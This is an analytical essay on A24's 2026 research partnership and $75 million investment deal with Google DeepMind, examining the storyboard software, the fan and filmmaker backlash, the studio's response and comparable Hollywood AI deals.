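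Nobody has described how the director tells the application what to draw. It could take a page of the script, a typed description, a rough sketch, photographs of a location or a simple 3D model of the set. Nobody has described how it would handle revisions either. A storyboard artist redraws the frame after a note such as "closer, and from her side of the table", but it is unclear what the application would do.

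These gaps make it difficult to judge what Belsky told the Journal. He said that what A24 was building would not resemble "the prompted generation type of AI", which he acknowledged makes people uncomfortable. In prompted generation, a user types a request and the model produces a finished picture or clip, filling in everything the request left out. TechRepublic took him to mean that A24 Labs was not making full video from text prompts. That reading is probably right, and the difference is real because nothing the application draws has to appear in the film.

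Belsky's statement is less convincing as a description of the technology. A program that generates storyboards with AI is generative AI, and it needs input that specifies what to generate. If the director pastes in a page of the script, that page is a prompt, whatever the interface looks like. Belsky has a much better case if the director draws stick figures or moves a camera around a rough 3D room, and the software only turns that layout into a clearer picture. The director would then be choosing the angle, the distance and the positions of the actors, which are most of what a storyboard is meant to show. This would somewhat resemble how Parsons works in Blender. A24 has not shown which kind of tool it is building.

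Belsky also complained that AI developers wrongly pitch their products as a way to make films cheaper and faster instead of better. ScreenHub took this to mean that A24 does not intend to make films cheaper or faster. As The Next Web and TechRepublic report it, Belsky was criticising other people's sales pitch, which commits A24 to less. An application that draws in seconds what takes an artist days speeds up the work however it is marketed. A director might use the saved time to try 20 versions of a scene, the kind of creative risk Belsky had already argued for in 2025, while a producer might prefer to save the artist's fee. ScreenHub noted that nobody had said what would happen to existing storyboard artists.

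### What the companies did not disclose

A24 and Google did not say which filmmakers would take part. This matters more at A24 than at other studios, because Google, in its post, calls the company the industry's "most filmmaker-forward studio" and promises that creators will shape the tools. A well-known director explaining why they had joined would have been better evidence for that promise than anything in the launch statements.

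They also did not say who would own the tools. If A24 does, it could keep them in-house for directors who want them, whereas Google could sell them to other studios, including ones with less interest in creative control. Hassabis spoke of building "new AI features", which sounds like something for Google's own products, but he did not name any. The companies did not disclose what data the storyboard application learns from, or whether A24 would tell audiences when a film had used it.

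Some of this may have been undecided. Google wrote that the partnership's goals, technical outputs and creative milestones "will evolve over time", which is normal for research. But it meant that on 22 June A24 was asking its fans to trust a project whose results it could not yet describe.

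## 22 to 26 June 2026: the protest and its objections

Fans began attacking the Google deal within hours of the announcement on 22 June. Landymore, in *A24 Fans in Meltdown After It Enters AI Partnership With Google*, quoted a viral post on X that read "There goes A24" and others that read "Why do they keep forcing AI on us" and "Rest in Peace A24 2012-2026". Dotan (2026), in *Hollywood's AI Anxiety on Full Display as Google's A24 Investment Draws Fire*, wrote that Film Twitter had sunk into "full despair". On A24's Instagram account, one commenter promised never to see another A24 film if the company used AI, and many others liked the comment, according to a news report on Newswav.

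Film writers were publishing against the deal by the same evening. Ruimy (2026), in *A24 Partners With Google in $75M AI Deal*, preferred "human hands" at the helm and reminded upset readers that AI would succeed in film only if they bought tickets for it. Ruimy also noted the unlucky timing, as news had broken a day earlier that A24 had passed on *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's film about OpenAI head Sam Altman. Ruimy calls the film anti-AI, but Focus, Warner Bros. and Netflix had also turned it down, so A24's decision is weak evidence of any connection to Google.

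Fans voiced much of their anger on r/A24, a Reddit forum for the company's fans. By 23 June several people had posted there that they were cancelling their AAA24 memberships, according to Kotaku. Sundberg and Kim (2026) reported in *A24 fans respond to Google's $75 million investment* that on 25 June the forum had a "megathread", a single thread for everything on one subject, and fans were posting screenshots of their cancellations.

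A screenshot like this shows that one person cancelled their subscription, but not whether they rejoined when the next film they wanted to see came out. Neither Kotaku nor Sundberg and Kim counted the posts. Still, cancelling took more commitment than complaining on X, because these fans gave up a ticket to every A24 release.

Also on 22 June, someone started a three-paragraph petition on Change.org, *End A24's partnership with Google to Develop AI tools* (2026), on behalf of "enthusiasts and advocates of artistic cinema". Its author argues that AI will take work from artists, "even when used for things like storyboarding", and lead to more data centres. The author also argues that the deal is bad for A24, because the company built its brand on prestige, loyalty and goodwill, and the people who love its films are "largely opposed to this use of AI". The author calls the petition a signal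 of the bad will that the deal will create. The page shows 397, apparently the number of signatures, which is very few for a company with about three million Instagram followers.

The petition gives no evidence of what A24's supporters think. In *A24 Films succumbs to the AI darkside*, Bellamy (2026) tried to find some by comparing two figures. According to Variety, 85 per cent of the people who saw *Backrooms* were under 35, and in a Pew Research poll from the same month, about half of people under 30 expected AI to make life harder. So a good part of A24's young audience was probably wary of AI. But about half is too few to justify the word "largely", and someone who worries about what AI will do to society may not care whether a director uses it to plan a shot.

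### The filmmakers who objected

Most of the people journalists quoted in those five days were fans, and most were anonymous. Howard (2026), in *Google and A24's AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well*, wrote that many filmmakers were unhappy too, but quoted only one on the deal, Justine Bateman, an actor and director who had advised the actors' union on AI during its 2023 strike. In a post that nss magazine dates to 22 June, she called the deal "quite disappointing" from a company that had just profited from a "staunchly anti-AI" director. She then warned all of A24's directors to expect changes to their films against their wishes.

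Kane Parsons, the director she meant, commented within days on his Discord server, an online chat community for his followers. When someone brought up a possible *Backrooms* sequel with A24, Parsons answered that he was "making it very clear those resources are not to be spent on *Backrooms*", according to *A24 Is Just Making Fans Angrier With Its Latest Defense Of AI* (Parker, 2026). He called A24 "a big machine" and said that he had no input on the investment and could not imagine the decision was popular with most directors.

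This is much better evidence than his interviews from before the deal, though he was guessing about the other directors. He also did not threaten to leave A24 in the remarks Parker quotes. Parker thought the company might worry more about losing him for a sequel than about its fans, which seems right given what the first film earned.

Film crews are harder to identify. Domus' *What happens if A24 wants to make arthouse cinema with AI?* quotes a Reddit forum for the Los Angeles film industry, where one professional expected crews to lose hours, benefits and "the ability to make a living". Others there urged caution because A24 had published few details. Reddit does not verify users' jobs, so some of these people may have been fans as well.

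### Work for storyboard artists

The worry about jobs starts with A24 Labs' storyboard software, the only application A24 has named. If the software works well, a producer can hire a storyboard artist for fewer days or not at all. Belsky gave assurances about creative control but promised nothing about employment.

No Film School's *What You Need to Know About A24's Partnership with Google DeepMind* argued that cheaper production almost always means fewer paid hours for crews, concept artists and post-production specialists. In *A24's Divisive New Deal Could Lose Movie Studio Its Identity & Fans*, Nash (2026) described a slippery slope in which studios first use AI for tasks they consider menial, such as help with storyboards, and later push out creative workers to save money.

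Boardroom's *A24 Built Its Brand on Artists; Now It's Betting on AI* (2026) cited a 2024 study based on a survey of 300 entertainment executives. Three-quarters of them said that AI tools had helped their companies eliminate, reduce or merge jobs. The study forecast that AI would adversely affect nearly 204,000 positions over the following three years, with sound engineers, voice actors, concept artists and entry-level staff among the first affected.

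The figure of 204,000 in that forecast may include more than lay-offs, because "adversely affected" can also describe someone who keeps a job but works fewer hours or takes over half of a colleague's work. The consultancy CVL Economics produced the study for a group of artists' organisations, which had an interest in the result, although executives, not artists, filled in the survey. The three years were not yet over in June 2026, and even a large fall in jobs by then would be hard to attribute to AI, because many of the big studios had been cutting their spending on new work anyway.

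The list of threatened jobs includes concept artists, who paint what a character, costume or place will look like before anyone makes it. Their work is close to storyboarding, and some people do both.

Boardroom argued that the danger had grown because AI had improved so much since 2024. That is a good reason to expect more losses, but neither Boardroom nor No Film School said how many storyboard or concept artists had lost work by 2026. The newer evidence in the dispute was about tools. Martin Scorsese, who had recently become an adviser to the AI company Black Forest Labs, said that advanced software could greatly speed up the tedious parts of storyboarding. Scorsese has long drawn his own storyboards, so the software may save his own time, but on a film whose director can't draw, it would reduce a storyboard artist's paid hours.

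Some critics objected to a much bigger plan than the one the companies had announced. Showbiz411's *Future Shock* (2026) described A24 Labs as a way to make "cheap, fast movies without getting people involved". Domus listed screenplay analysis, editing, colour grading and motion capture among the uses of Google's money. Google mentioned none of these in its announcement, but it said the goals would evolve and did not rule them out. Domus also acknowledged there was no evidence A24 intended to replace creative workers.

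The storyboard application probably puts few jobs at risk at A24 itself. The company releases about 20 films a year and produces only some of them. The cheapest of those may have no budget for a storyboard artist, in which case the software would give the director drawings that nobody would otherwise have made.

The effect could be much larger if Google sells the application to other studios, or if those studios take A24's example as permission to use something similar. Many of the people Domus read feared that a company with A24's reputation would make the practice respectable. Unions may not be much help to storyboard artists. Actors ratified a four-year contract that June with protections against synthetic performers, according to the report on Newswav, but a program that draws storyboards doesn't create performers.

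So this objection does apply to the Google deal, and A24 could have answered part of it by promising to keep hiring storyboard artists. The forecast of 204,000 jobs covers generative AI across the whole entertainment business and is very little evidence about A24 in particular.

### Control of the films

Bateman based the warning on a new version of the 1939 film *The Wizard of Oz*, which opened in August 2025 at the Sphere, a Las Vegas venue whose screen curves up and around the audience. The original picture is almost square and far too small for such a screen. Google's AI models sharpened it and generated imagery beyond the edges of the frame, including parts of actors that the camera had cut off. Bateman wrote that Google had "bastardized" the film by putting the faces of company bosses into a crowd and "removing the director's focus choices".

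The complaint about focus is serious because a director and cinematographer decide which part of a shot is sharp. A blurred background, for example, keeps the viewer looking at an actor's face. If software makes everything sharp, the viewer's eye can wander to the scenery, and the shot no longer works as its makers intended.

Still, the case doesn't apply well to A24. Warner Bros. owned *The Wizard of Oz* and took part in the project, so Google was supplying technology to a company that already had the right to change the film. Victor Fleming, the credited director, had died in 1949 and could not object. Google reportedly gets no access to A24's library under their deal. The storyboard application is also for use before a shoot, when there is no finished film to alter. Bateman told "all A24 directors" to prepare for alterations, but nothing in the known terms supports so broad a prediction.

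She was right, though, that the owner of a film can change it over its director's objections. American law gives a director few rights over a film once a company owns the copyright. In the 1980s Ted Turner's company had black-and-white films coloured by computer, including *The Maltese Falcon*. Its director, John Huston, protested but could not stop it.

The exclusion of the library limits what Google may do with A24's films. As far as anyone has reported, it does not limit what A24 may do with them, using Google's tools or anybody else's. A24's directors therefore depend on their contracts with A24. Many have had final cut, but that normally covers the cinema version, and a director would need to check whether it also covers a later version for a giant screen.

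Directors could also lose control in a less dramatic way, which Bateman did not mention. Ruimy reported a worry in the industry that AI tools meant for artists "could interfere in ways creators don't fully control". Where the director leaves the camera height or the lighting open, an image generator tends to default to whatever was common in its training images. A director with 200 shots to plan may accept the first decent frame for most of them. The film would then become more conventional even if no executive had asked for changes.

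One of the commenters in Domus made the related argument that computer-generated imagery (CGI) "replaced the medium, not the artist", whereas AI is "an outsourced service". Visual-effects professionals disagreed. They have used machine learning for years on technical work such as rotoscoping, tracing an actor's outline frame by frame so that the background can be changed. Both sides have a point, because tracing an outline has a right answer, unlike choosing a camera angle. How far the commenter's objection applies to A24 depends on whether the director or the software chooses the camera angle in the storyboard application, and on whether directors can refuse to use it.

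No Film School raised the more distant fear that, after ten years of learning how A24's filmmakers work, an AI system might be able to direct a film, and A24 might then decide not to hire a director. Neither company has proposed this, and it would be a strange decision for A24, which sells films on the strength of their directors.

### Profiting from Parsons

Others besides Bateman brought up *Backrooms*. The People's Movies' *Google & A24 AI Deal Receives Scolding Response* described a post on X noting that Parsons wished he could make generative AI disappear and claiming that he had "just made A24 $277.5 million last month". Another user noted that much of the film's marketing had been about Blender, the free program Parsons learned on, and how anyone could use it. The user called it "just insane" to see that succeed and then decide to push for AI.

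Both posts get some details wrong. The $277.5 million appears to be ticket sales, of which cinemas usually keep around half, and A24 also had partners in the production. The company had been talking to DeepMind since before January 2025, so the deal was not a response to the success of *Backrooms*, although A24 could have delayed the announcement.

One Instagram commenter claimed that A24 had "explicitly agreed" with Parsons and filmgoers that films should not contain generative AI. There is no sign of any such agreement. A24 paid for a film by a director with strong opinions, as it often does, but that did not commit the company to sharing them. It presumably also works with directors who would like to try the tools.

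The complaint is stronger as an objection to how A24 makes its money. A24 had sold *Backrooms* partly as the work of Parsons, a young man who built his own world by hand, and some people bought tickets for that reason. Films like this gave A24 the reputation that attracted Google, and A24 then lent that reputation to a technology Parsons despises, without asking him. One Bluesky user extended the complaint to all of A24's directors, writing that the company had built its name on talented filmmakers, had convinced people that it made films it only distributed, and was now "selling those filmmakers out".

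*A24 Wants You to Be Nice About Its Google AI Deal* (Carter, 2026) reports that fans called the deal ironic and a betrayal. "Ironic" seems fair, but "betrayal" is harder to defend while Parsons can still keep Google's resources away from his own films. "Betrayal" would fit if A24 made him use them on a sequel. This objection is almost entirely about A24, and few people would have made it against a studio not publicly known for backing directors.

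### Whether A24 needed the money

An artist on X who professed great affection for A24 told the company that it was doing well enough already and didn't "need google money", according to Howard. Nash also called the deal "needless", at least on paper, and thought it risked goodwill that the company had taken years to build.

A good deal of evidence supports them. *Backrooms* had passed $300 million worldwide on the day of the announcement, and investors had valued A24 at $3.5 billion two years earlier. Observations on film art (2024), a blog by film scholars, suggested that this valuation might end the idea that A24 was in trouble after expensive failures like *Beau Is Afraid*. Gonzalez (2026), in *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash*, repeated that Google's investment was tied to the AI deal and was not a capital raise, so A24 does not seem to have been looking for cash.

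None of these figures shows how much money A24 had to spend. A valuation estimates what a company is worth, not how much cash it has, and ticket sales reach a studio slowly and after deductions. A24 is a private company and does not publish its accounts. It was also about to make a film that would reportedly cost around $175 million, more than twice what Google was paying. Most likely, A24 could have managed without the $75 million but was glad to have it.

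Even if the artist on X was right, A24 also got access to DeepMind's researchers and computers, which it could not easily buy elsewhere. This weakens the objection as a reason to reject the partnership, but the two companies could have worked together on research without Google investing in A24. Fans might well have protested against that arrangement too, but they could not have said that A24 had sold itself. Neither company explained why the research needed an investment.

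### Data centres and training data

The petition's complaint about data centres would apply to any studio that works with a large AI company. Data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, use a great deal of electricity, and many also use water for cooling. An Instagram commenter complained to A24 that data centres bring "endless destruction".

The deal's direct contribution must be tiny. Google is paying A24 the $75 million, so A24 is not funding data centres. Google's parent company was also planning to spend that much on capital projects every few hours. Drawing still pictures for a few films a year takes much less computing than generating video for millions of people. If A24 had refused, Google would almost certainly have built the same number of data centres.

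The argument is stronger when applied to the deal's later effects. No Film School suggested that Google wants young directors to get used to its video models at A24 and take them along to bigger studios. If that works, many more people will generate video, which does need more computers. A24 would then have helped data centres grow by making the technology attractive, though it would be very hard to say by how much.

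The petition does not mention training data, though that issue may have angered more people. Bellamy wrote that people who loathe AI do so because companies trained it on "stolen human perspiration" and use it as an excuse to get rid of employees. According to No Film School, many fans thought A24 was giving "a prestigious stamp of approval" to models trained on the work of thousands of independent artists without their permission.

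Keeping A24's own films away from Google did nothing for those artists. The company could have answered this complaint only by building its tools on a model trained on licensed work, or by not making the deal. Promises about creative control don't address the objection that the models themselves were built from stolen work.

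## Late June and July 2026: A24's reply and the case against the protest

A24 answered its critics through the technology magazine WIRED, in a story headlined *A24 Knows You're Mad About the Google AI Collab*. The story included a statement from Sophia Shin, who handles A24's communications, and film outlets were repeating the statement by 26 June. In TheWrap, Gonzalez summed up Shin's position as wanting to shape the technology so that outsiders don't impose it on artists.

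Shin called the deal "a research partnership" in which A24 would have "an active hand in shaping new tools and workflows". She said the company did not take its relationship with its audience for granted. She said it wanted to "dictate what tools get built for artists", so that artists could influence the tools before being expected to use them, and that it would rather have "a seat at the table" than not take part.

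Dark Horizons' *A24 Responds To Its AI Deal Backlash* printed a franker part of the statement. "Truth is we don't necessarily love any of the current AI outputs onscreen," Shin said, adding that she did not know whether A24 would ever make technology "on that front". She said the partnership was mostly about learning and helping with "pain points in workflows behind the scenes".

This was the closest A24 came to agreeing with its fans, although the wording still allows the company to put AI images on screen once it likes them better. Whether storyboarding counts as one of the "pain points" also depends on whose she meant. A director who waits a week for drawings might call it one, but the artist is paid for that week of work.

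Shin also told WIRED that there were no plans to turn A24's existing titles into generative AI tools, according to Shopifreaks' *A24 defends its Google DeepMind AI partnership after fan backlash* (2026). The newsletter, which mainly covers online shopping and is not an ideal source, contrasted A24's position with Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI, which had since collapsed. If its summary is accurate, Shin went a little further than the launch terms, which restricted only Google, but did not rule out making such tools later.

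Dark Horizons reported that the response to the statement "hasn't been great".

### A seat at the table

Shin's argument works if AI filmmaking tools are coming whatever A24 does, if A24 can change them, and if its filmmakers have a say in the changes. There is good evidence that the tools are coming, less that A24 can change them, and very little so far that its filmmakers will have a say.

Hollywood was expecting AI tools. *The Elephant in the Room* (Dotan, 2025), a Vanity Fair feature, described AI as the only thing anyone in the business could talk about. The deals companies made are stronger evidence. No Film School said Netflix had bought InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI company, for a reported $600 million, eight times what Google put into A24. Lionsgate had arranged for Runway, which makes AI video software, to build models trained on Lionsgate's films. Google had also developed several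 versions of its video model, Veo, without A24's help. If A24 had turned Google down, filmmakers would still have had plenty of AI tools.

But A24's directors would not necessarily have had to use them. Parsons makes films without generative AI, and he had just made the company's biggest hit. The prediction also becomes more likely to come true when respected companies act on it, because a director who hears that even A24 is working with Google has one less reason to refuse.

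*Indie Companies*, a report on the critic Emanuel Levy's website, describes the studios as having "oscillated between partnerships and lawsuits" in their dealings with AI companies. Disney, for example, joined Universal in suing the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, then signed its deal with OpenAI that December. So AI will probably be common in filmmaking, but the terms are still undecided. Shin's argument also depends on the terms being undecided, since otherwise A24 would have nothing to shape.

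A24's chances of influencing the tools look better because so little had been built when it joined. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *A24 and Google Deepmind just signed an AI research deal*, Belsky posted that the workflows were still "TBD". A24 Labs had begun its own storyboard application and could presumably decide how that worked. A24 also has some bargaining power, because Google wants filmmakers' approval and would be embarrassed if A24 left the deal. As TechRepublic notes, the agreement is nonexclusive, so A24 could take its ideas to another supplier.

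"Dictate" is still much stronger than Google's wording. Google wrote in its announcement that A24 and its filmmakers "can help shape" the technology and would provide "feedback and guidance", which DeepMind could ignore. Neither company has announced that A24 can veto a feature or decide which other studios get the tools.

A24 is also likely to have the most influence over the parts of a tool that a director sees. If the storyboard software keeps drawing scenes from eye level, for example, A24 Labs could add a control for lowering the camera. But if the software runs on one of Google's models, Google would decide whether to retrain that model, and it has already chosen whose pictures the model was trained on. Many of the protesters cared more about those pictures than about the controls.

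Shin said that A24 would dictate and that artists would have a voice, which would leave artists with much less power than A24. nss magazine, which defended the deal, expected directors to test, criticise and guide the tools. That would be a real role, but it would begin after A24 had chosen its partner and taken the money. Parsons, who directed the company's most successful film, said he had no input on the investment.

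mxdwn Movies' *A24 Gives Explanation For Research Partnership With Google's AI Unit* (2026) reports that there is "no directive" for filmmakers to use the tools. For directors this probably matters more than a voice in the research, because someone who can say no has some control even if nobody asks for their opinion.

Nobody would make a storyboard artist use the software, but the artist could lose work when a director chooses it. Shin spoke of "artists" as though they all wanted the same thing. The directors who test a storyboard application are customers for a product that competes with storyboard artists, so giving directors a say does not represent those artists.

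### Refusing as a way to take part

Will Schube, who wrote Boardroom's article on the deal, rejected Shin's choice between the table and the sidelines. He called it a mistake to equate "a refusal to acquiesce" with standing aside. He argued that if A24 had opposed AI, it would have been "on the field, defending cinema and filmmakers", with its fans' support. He thought companies like A24 had a responsibility to protect workers "rather than inviting wolves to the dinner table".

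Refusal has worked in Hollywood before. Film and television writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use it.

People in film can also take part without accepting an AI company's money. *A24 Against Itself* (Drăgan, 2026) mentions that the actor Cate Blanchett was launching the Human Consent Registry, a website meant to give people a say in how AI systems use their personal data. Daniel Kwan wants the whole industry to negotiate rules together. He and his producer Jonathan Wang appeared on a panel at the Sundance Film Festival with Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher. Ng wrote that he had gone there to learn about filmmakers' anxieties and "build bridges".

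But the writers succeeded because thousands of them refused at once and the studios needed scripts. A24 is one company, and Google could have offered the same partnership to another studio, perhaps one that cares less about what directors want. Schube does not explain how a refusal by A24 would have saved a storyboard artist's job at Netflix.

Refusing would have kept A24's name away from Google's tools, though, and A24 had complete control over that. A24's gains from joining depend largely on whether Google listens. Schube is right that refusing would have been a way to take part, but he probably overestimates how much it would have achieved.

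A24 also had more options than either of them mentioned. It could have agreed to take part only if the model was trained solely on licensed work, or asked Google to let it publish the clause protecting its library. It may have tried, but nothing in Shin's statement suggests that it did.

### The Newcomer column

Dotan returned to the subject on 1 July in the newsletter Newcomer and called the announcement "fairly innocuous" and the film purists' pushback "understandable but misplaced". Only the opening of the column is free to read, and it includes one piece of evidence for this view but not the full argument.

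Unnamed "sources close to the studio" told Dotan that A24 knew people were angry, but denied that the company was forcing AI on filmmakers from the top for business reasons. They said the push to explore the tools "came from the artists themselves".

If that is true, some of the fans were defending A24's directors against something the directors had asked for. But people close to a studio under attack have an interest in saying so, and because they are anonymous, nobody can ask them which artists they meant. They could have meant well-known directors, visual-effects workers or the designers at A24 Labs, and the free part of the column doesn't name any artists.

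The missing names are only weak evidence against the claim that directors asked for AI. A director who admitted to it in June 2026 could expect the kind of criticism Brady Corbet got for using AI to adjust Hungarian pronunciation, and might well have preferred to let the studio take the blame.

The order of events is a bigger problem for the sources. A24 was in contact with DeepMind before it hired Belsky, so management was looking into AI by the start of 2025 at the latest. FutureParty reported that Belsky would start work that March on "undisclosed projects" to give filmmakers tools. By August the plans for A24 Labs included predictive marketing, which a director seems unlikely to have pushed for.

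Directors may still have asked for help in private, and A24 may have hired Belsky in response. Most likely some artists were curious and executives turned their curiosity into a company strategy, in which case both the sources and the fans were partly right.

### What A24's filmmakers have said and done

The best support for Dotan's sources comes from *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which won A24 seven Oscars. Evan Halleck, a visual-effects artist on the film, used an AI tool from Runway to cut elements out of green-screen shots faster. Digital Trends, citing his interview with Variety, reports that he wished he had started using such tools sooner. He spoke of a "Hollywood 2.0" in which everyone could make the kind of blockbusters that only a handful of people could make before.

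Dávid Jancsó, the editor of *The Brutalist*, which A24 only distributed, also wanted to save time on the film's Hungarian dialogue. Both men had a slow technical job to finish and used software that was already on sale. Their experience is a good argument for letting film workers choose their own tools, but a weaker one for the Google deal, because neither needed A24 to take an investment from an AI company and neither was using AI to plan shots.

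The directors are more divided. Kwan would accept AI if the industry agreed on rules for it, and his co-director, Daniel Scheinert, has sounded cautiously optimistic about AI as a tool. Scott Beck and Bryan Woods put a notice against generative AI in the credits of *Heretic*. All four expressed these views before June 2026, so they were commenting on AI, not on Google's investment.

Parsons did comment on the investment, and said he would keep Google's resources away from *Backrooms*. SiliconANGLE's *Google forms research partnership with A24 Films* (2026) reported that many of A24's young filmmakers disapprove of AI, but its example was also Parsons. Justine Bateman, the other filmmaker whom journalists quoted most, was warning A24's directors, not speaking for them. So the claim that A24's directors oppose the deal has nearly as little evidence as the claim that they asked for it, except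 that Parsons gave his name.

It therefore seems safe to believe that some people who work on A24's films want AI tools. It is much less certain that they pushed the company towards Google. Even if several famous directors had asked for the storyboard application, that would mainly address the fear that A24 was forcing it on directors, and storyboard artists would still have reason to object.

Dotan's word "purists" fits some of the protesters better than others. Anyone who thinks software spoils a film has a weak case. The film journal Reverse Shot, which considered the argument over *The Brutalist* "whipped-up", points out that film has always been inseparable from the technology that makes it possible. But the fans who contrasted *Backrooms* with the Google deal were praising Parsons for his work in Blender, which is software. They objected to a program making the artist's choices, and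 often to the material it had been trained on. The long history of machines in cinema doesn't answer either objection.

### IndieWire and No Film School

Brian Welk defended the deal in the trade publication IndieWire. Boardroom disagreed with his defence but called it "evenhanded" and quoted its main passage. Welk argued that if A24 could get early access to the technology and help shape it for the people it works with, "all the better for it". He saw the deal as an attempt to find out how technology might support filmmakers when its makers design it "from the start to serve creative vision".

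Much of this argument depends on Google listening to A24, and the passage gives no reason to believe that it will. Early access is a more certain benefit, since a studio that works beside DeepMind's researchers will almost certainly see new tools before its rivals do. That would help A24 and perhaps its directors, but it would do nothing for artists elsewhere.

Other Hollywood deals make Welk's case easier to accept. Even Boardroom conceded that A24's arrangement "looks innocent" beside that of Lionsgate, which took a stake in Runway and planned to create AI-driven series. A24 has announced nothing similar. nss magazine noted that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an agreement to produce films with AI, and considered $75 million a fairly standard sum next to A24's other recent funding.

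No Film School was "of two minds". It called the seat-at-the-table argument "a good one" and asked whether readers wouldn't rather have filmmakers involved in developing the tools. It said AI might save time and money and get more directors' work onto the big screen. But it also worried that filmmakers would be improving Google's software for free, and it wrote that the threat to crews' paid hours "will never change".

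Shin's one hopeful answer on jobs was that if AI leads to more films, "there will be more opportunities". This could be true for actors, editors and camera crews, who would still be needed on each extra film, but not for storyboard artists if software draws those storyboards too. Storyboards are also a small part of what most films cost, so saving on them would not pay for many more films. AI would have to make shooting or visual effects much cheaper before A24 could release noticeably more than its usual 20 or so films a year, and those are larger changes than the ones he was defending.

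### Which objections remain

These replies best address the fear that A24 was about to fill its films with AI-generated images. Shin said the company did not much like such images. The only use A24 has named is planning, and Google cannot use the library. A24 could change its mind, but someone who cancelled a membership because they expected AI actors in the next A24 film had probably misunderstood the deal.

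The replies only partly address directors' control. It is reassuring that directors have not been ordered to use the tools, and Parsons evidently felt free to refuse them in public. But he had just made a film that took more than $300 million. A first-time director who can't afford a storyboard artist would find it harder to refuse, and a commitment from A24 to protect that choice would have been worth more than the promise of a voice.

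In her published remarks, Shin did not discuss jobs or say whether A24 would keep hiring storyboard artists or consult them. She also did not address the complaint that AI companies trained their models on artists' work without permission, which A24 cannot undo by joining the research now.

Her argument strengthens the fans' objection that A24 was lending its good name to Google, because A24 has a place in the discussions largely because its name is valuable to Google. The Ankler, a newsletter about the entertainment business, described Google as powerful, indispensable and "aggressively uncool". A24 can help improve that image whether or not DeepMind ever takes its advice about a storyboard. A defender could reply that better tools would justify the endorsement, but fans would need to see the tools before they could agree.

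Domus listed intellectual property, data governance and control of the tools among the questions that the companies had left open, and expected "the real test" to come when the first projects made with the tools reached audiences. That would be a good test of AI images on screen, but not of the storyboarding application A24 is building, because audiences never see storyboards. They would not know whether a person or a program had drawn them unless A24 or the director said so.

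## Why A24 drew this reaction

Google's $75 million was small compared with other recent deals between film and AI companies. Disney had agreed to put $1 billion into OpenAI, and Netflix had bought an AI company. Teddy Kim, a former screenwriter, mentioned Disney and Netflix in the newsletter Feed Me on 25 June and expressed surprise at the backlash against A24. Two weeks later, Drăgan asked why the news had made "such a big splash" when Martin Scorsese was also taking up AI.

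### What commentators proposed

Kim guessed that A24's hardcore fans belong to the group "most hostile to AI" because they see it as a threat to artists and the whole creative economy.

Salon attributed the anger to fans' attachment to A24 itself. It argued that clever branding had led the most loyal fans to confuse a company that produces and distributes films with the art it pays for. Salon's writer had grown up on the films of Miramax, Harvey Weinstein's old company, and had concluded that no studio is a film lover's ally. Rucker went further in *A24's Google deal tests whether a cult brand can ever really scale*, writing that A24's audience treats the brand "as a personality trait". Fans who see A24 that way may feel that the Google deal reflects on them too.

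In *A24, Google DeepMind and the Dangerous Business of Selling Cool*, published in The Ankler, Barmack thought Google was "borrowing A24's cultural credibility" to make its plans for AI feel cooler and safer, and that its AI models were never the problem. State of Brand's *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 to Build AI Filmmaking Tools* (2026) had reached the same view on the day of the announcement, because the deal left out A24's films. This explains the fans' anger only if they also saw the deal that way, and some did, judging by their complaints about A24's stamp of approval.

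Other writers pointed to the timing. Parsons had said he wished generative AI would go away, and within the month the studio that released his hit had signed with DeepMind. Howard compared this to a "smash cut", an abrupt jump in a film from one scene to a very different one.

These explanations could all be true, but they have different implications. If A24's audience dislikes AI more than other people do, surveys should show it. If fans identify with the company, a similar company could face a similar reaction over an investor even if AI weren't involved. If people object to A24 lending its good name to AI, they should also turn on an individual who does the same. And if *Backrooms* made the difference, A24's fans should have reacted more calmly to earlier news about AI.

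### What surveys show about young adults

Nobody seems to have surveyed A24's fans about AI, so the nearest evidence concerns their age group. The audience for *Backrooms* was mostly under 35. Litman (2026), in *How Hollywood’s youngest filmmakers are exposing Gen Z’s real problem with AI*, writes that Gen Z leads in using AI tools but trusts them less than older Americans do. Graduates at two American universities had booed speakers for bringing up AI, and only 22 per cent of Gen Z were excited about it in a Gallup survey from April. Litman, who works for the advertising agency Ogilvy, contrasts Parsons and his generation with established names that have moved towards AI, including A24.

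The Pew Research Center happened to begin surveying 3,488 American adults on the day of the Google announcement. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By this measure young adults are not unusually hostile, since the figure was 51 per cent for people aged 30 to 49, 47 per cent for those aged 50 to 64, and 59 per cent for those over 64.

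Adults under 30 did stand out in another Pew survey, from February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 per cent of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of people aged 30 to 49 and 37 per cent of those over 49. McClain and Park add that adults under 30 are as likely to say chatbots hurt their own creativity as help it, which is closer to the fans' complaints about film.

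This gives Kim's guess only modest support. Age also cannot explain why A24 had more trouble than Disney or Netflix, since they too have millions of young customers. But Kim was writing about hardcore fans, and people who join a forum about a film company probably care more about artists than the average 25-year-old does. If so, the explanation depends on why such people were drawn to A24, and its brand is likely part of the reason.

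### Disney, Lionsgate and Netflix

The following deals and endorsements all came before Google's investment in A24.

| Case | Date | Terms | Recorded reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionsgate and Runway | 18 September 2024 | Runway trains a model on Lionsgate's library; price undisclosed | Filmmakers objected online |
| MUBI and Sequoia Capital | Late May 2025 | Sequoia invests $100 million for about 10 per cent | Filmmakers' letter, staff protest, fall of over 200,000 in subscribers |
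| Disney and OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Disney invests $1 billion and licenses over 200 characters | Alarm among film workers; little evidence about fans |
| Netflix and InterPositive | 5 March 2026 | Netflix buys the company for $587 million | Surprise in the film press; little sign of a protest |
| Martin Scorsese and Black Forest Labs | By 4 June 2026 | Scorsese becomes an adviser; payment undisclosed | Accusations of betrayal, some support |

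Disney's agreement with OpenAI, which was to last three years, was by far the most prominent of these. Roytburg (2025), in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood*, treated it as a peace settlement. It would have let the public use Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make and share videos of Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters, according to Videomaker's *Disney exits $1 billion deal after OpenAI announces the end of Sora*.

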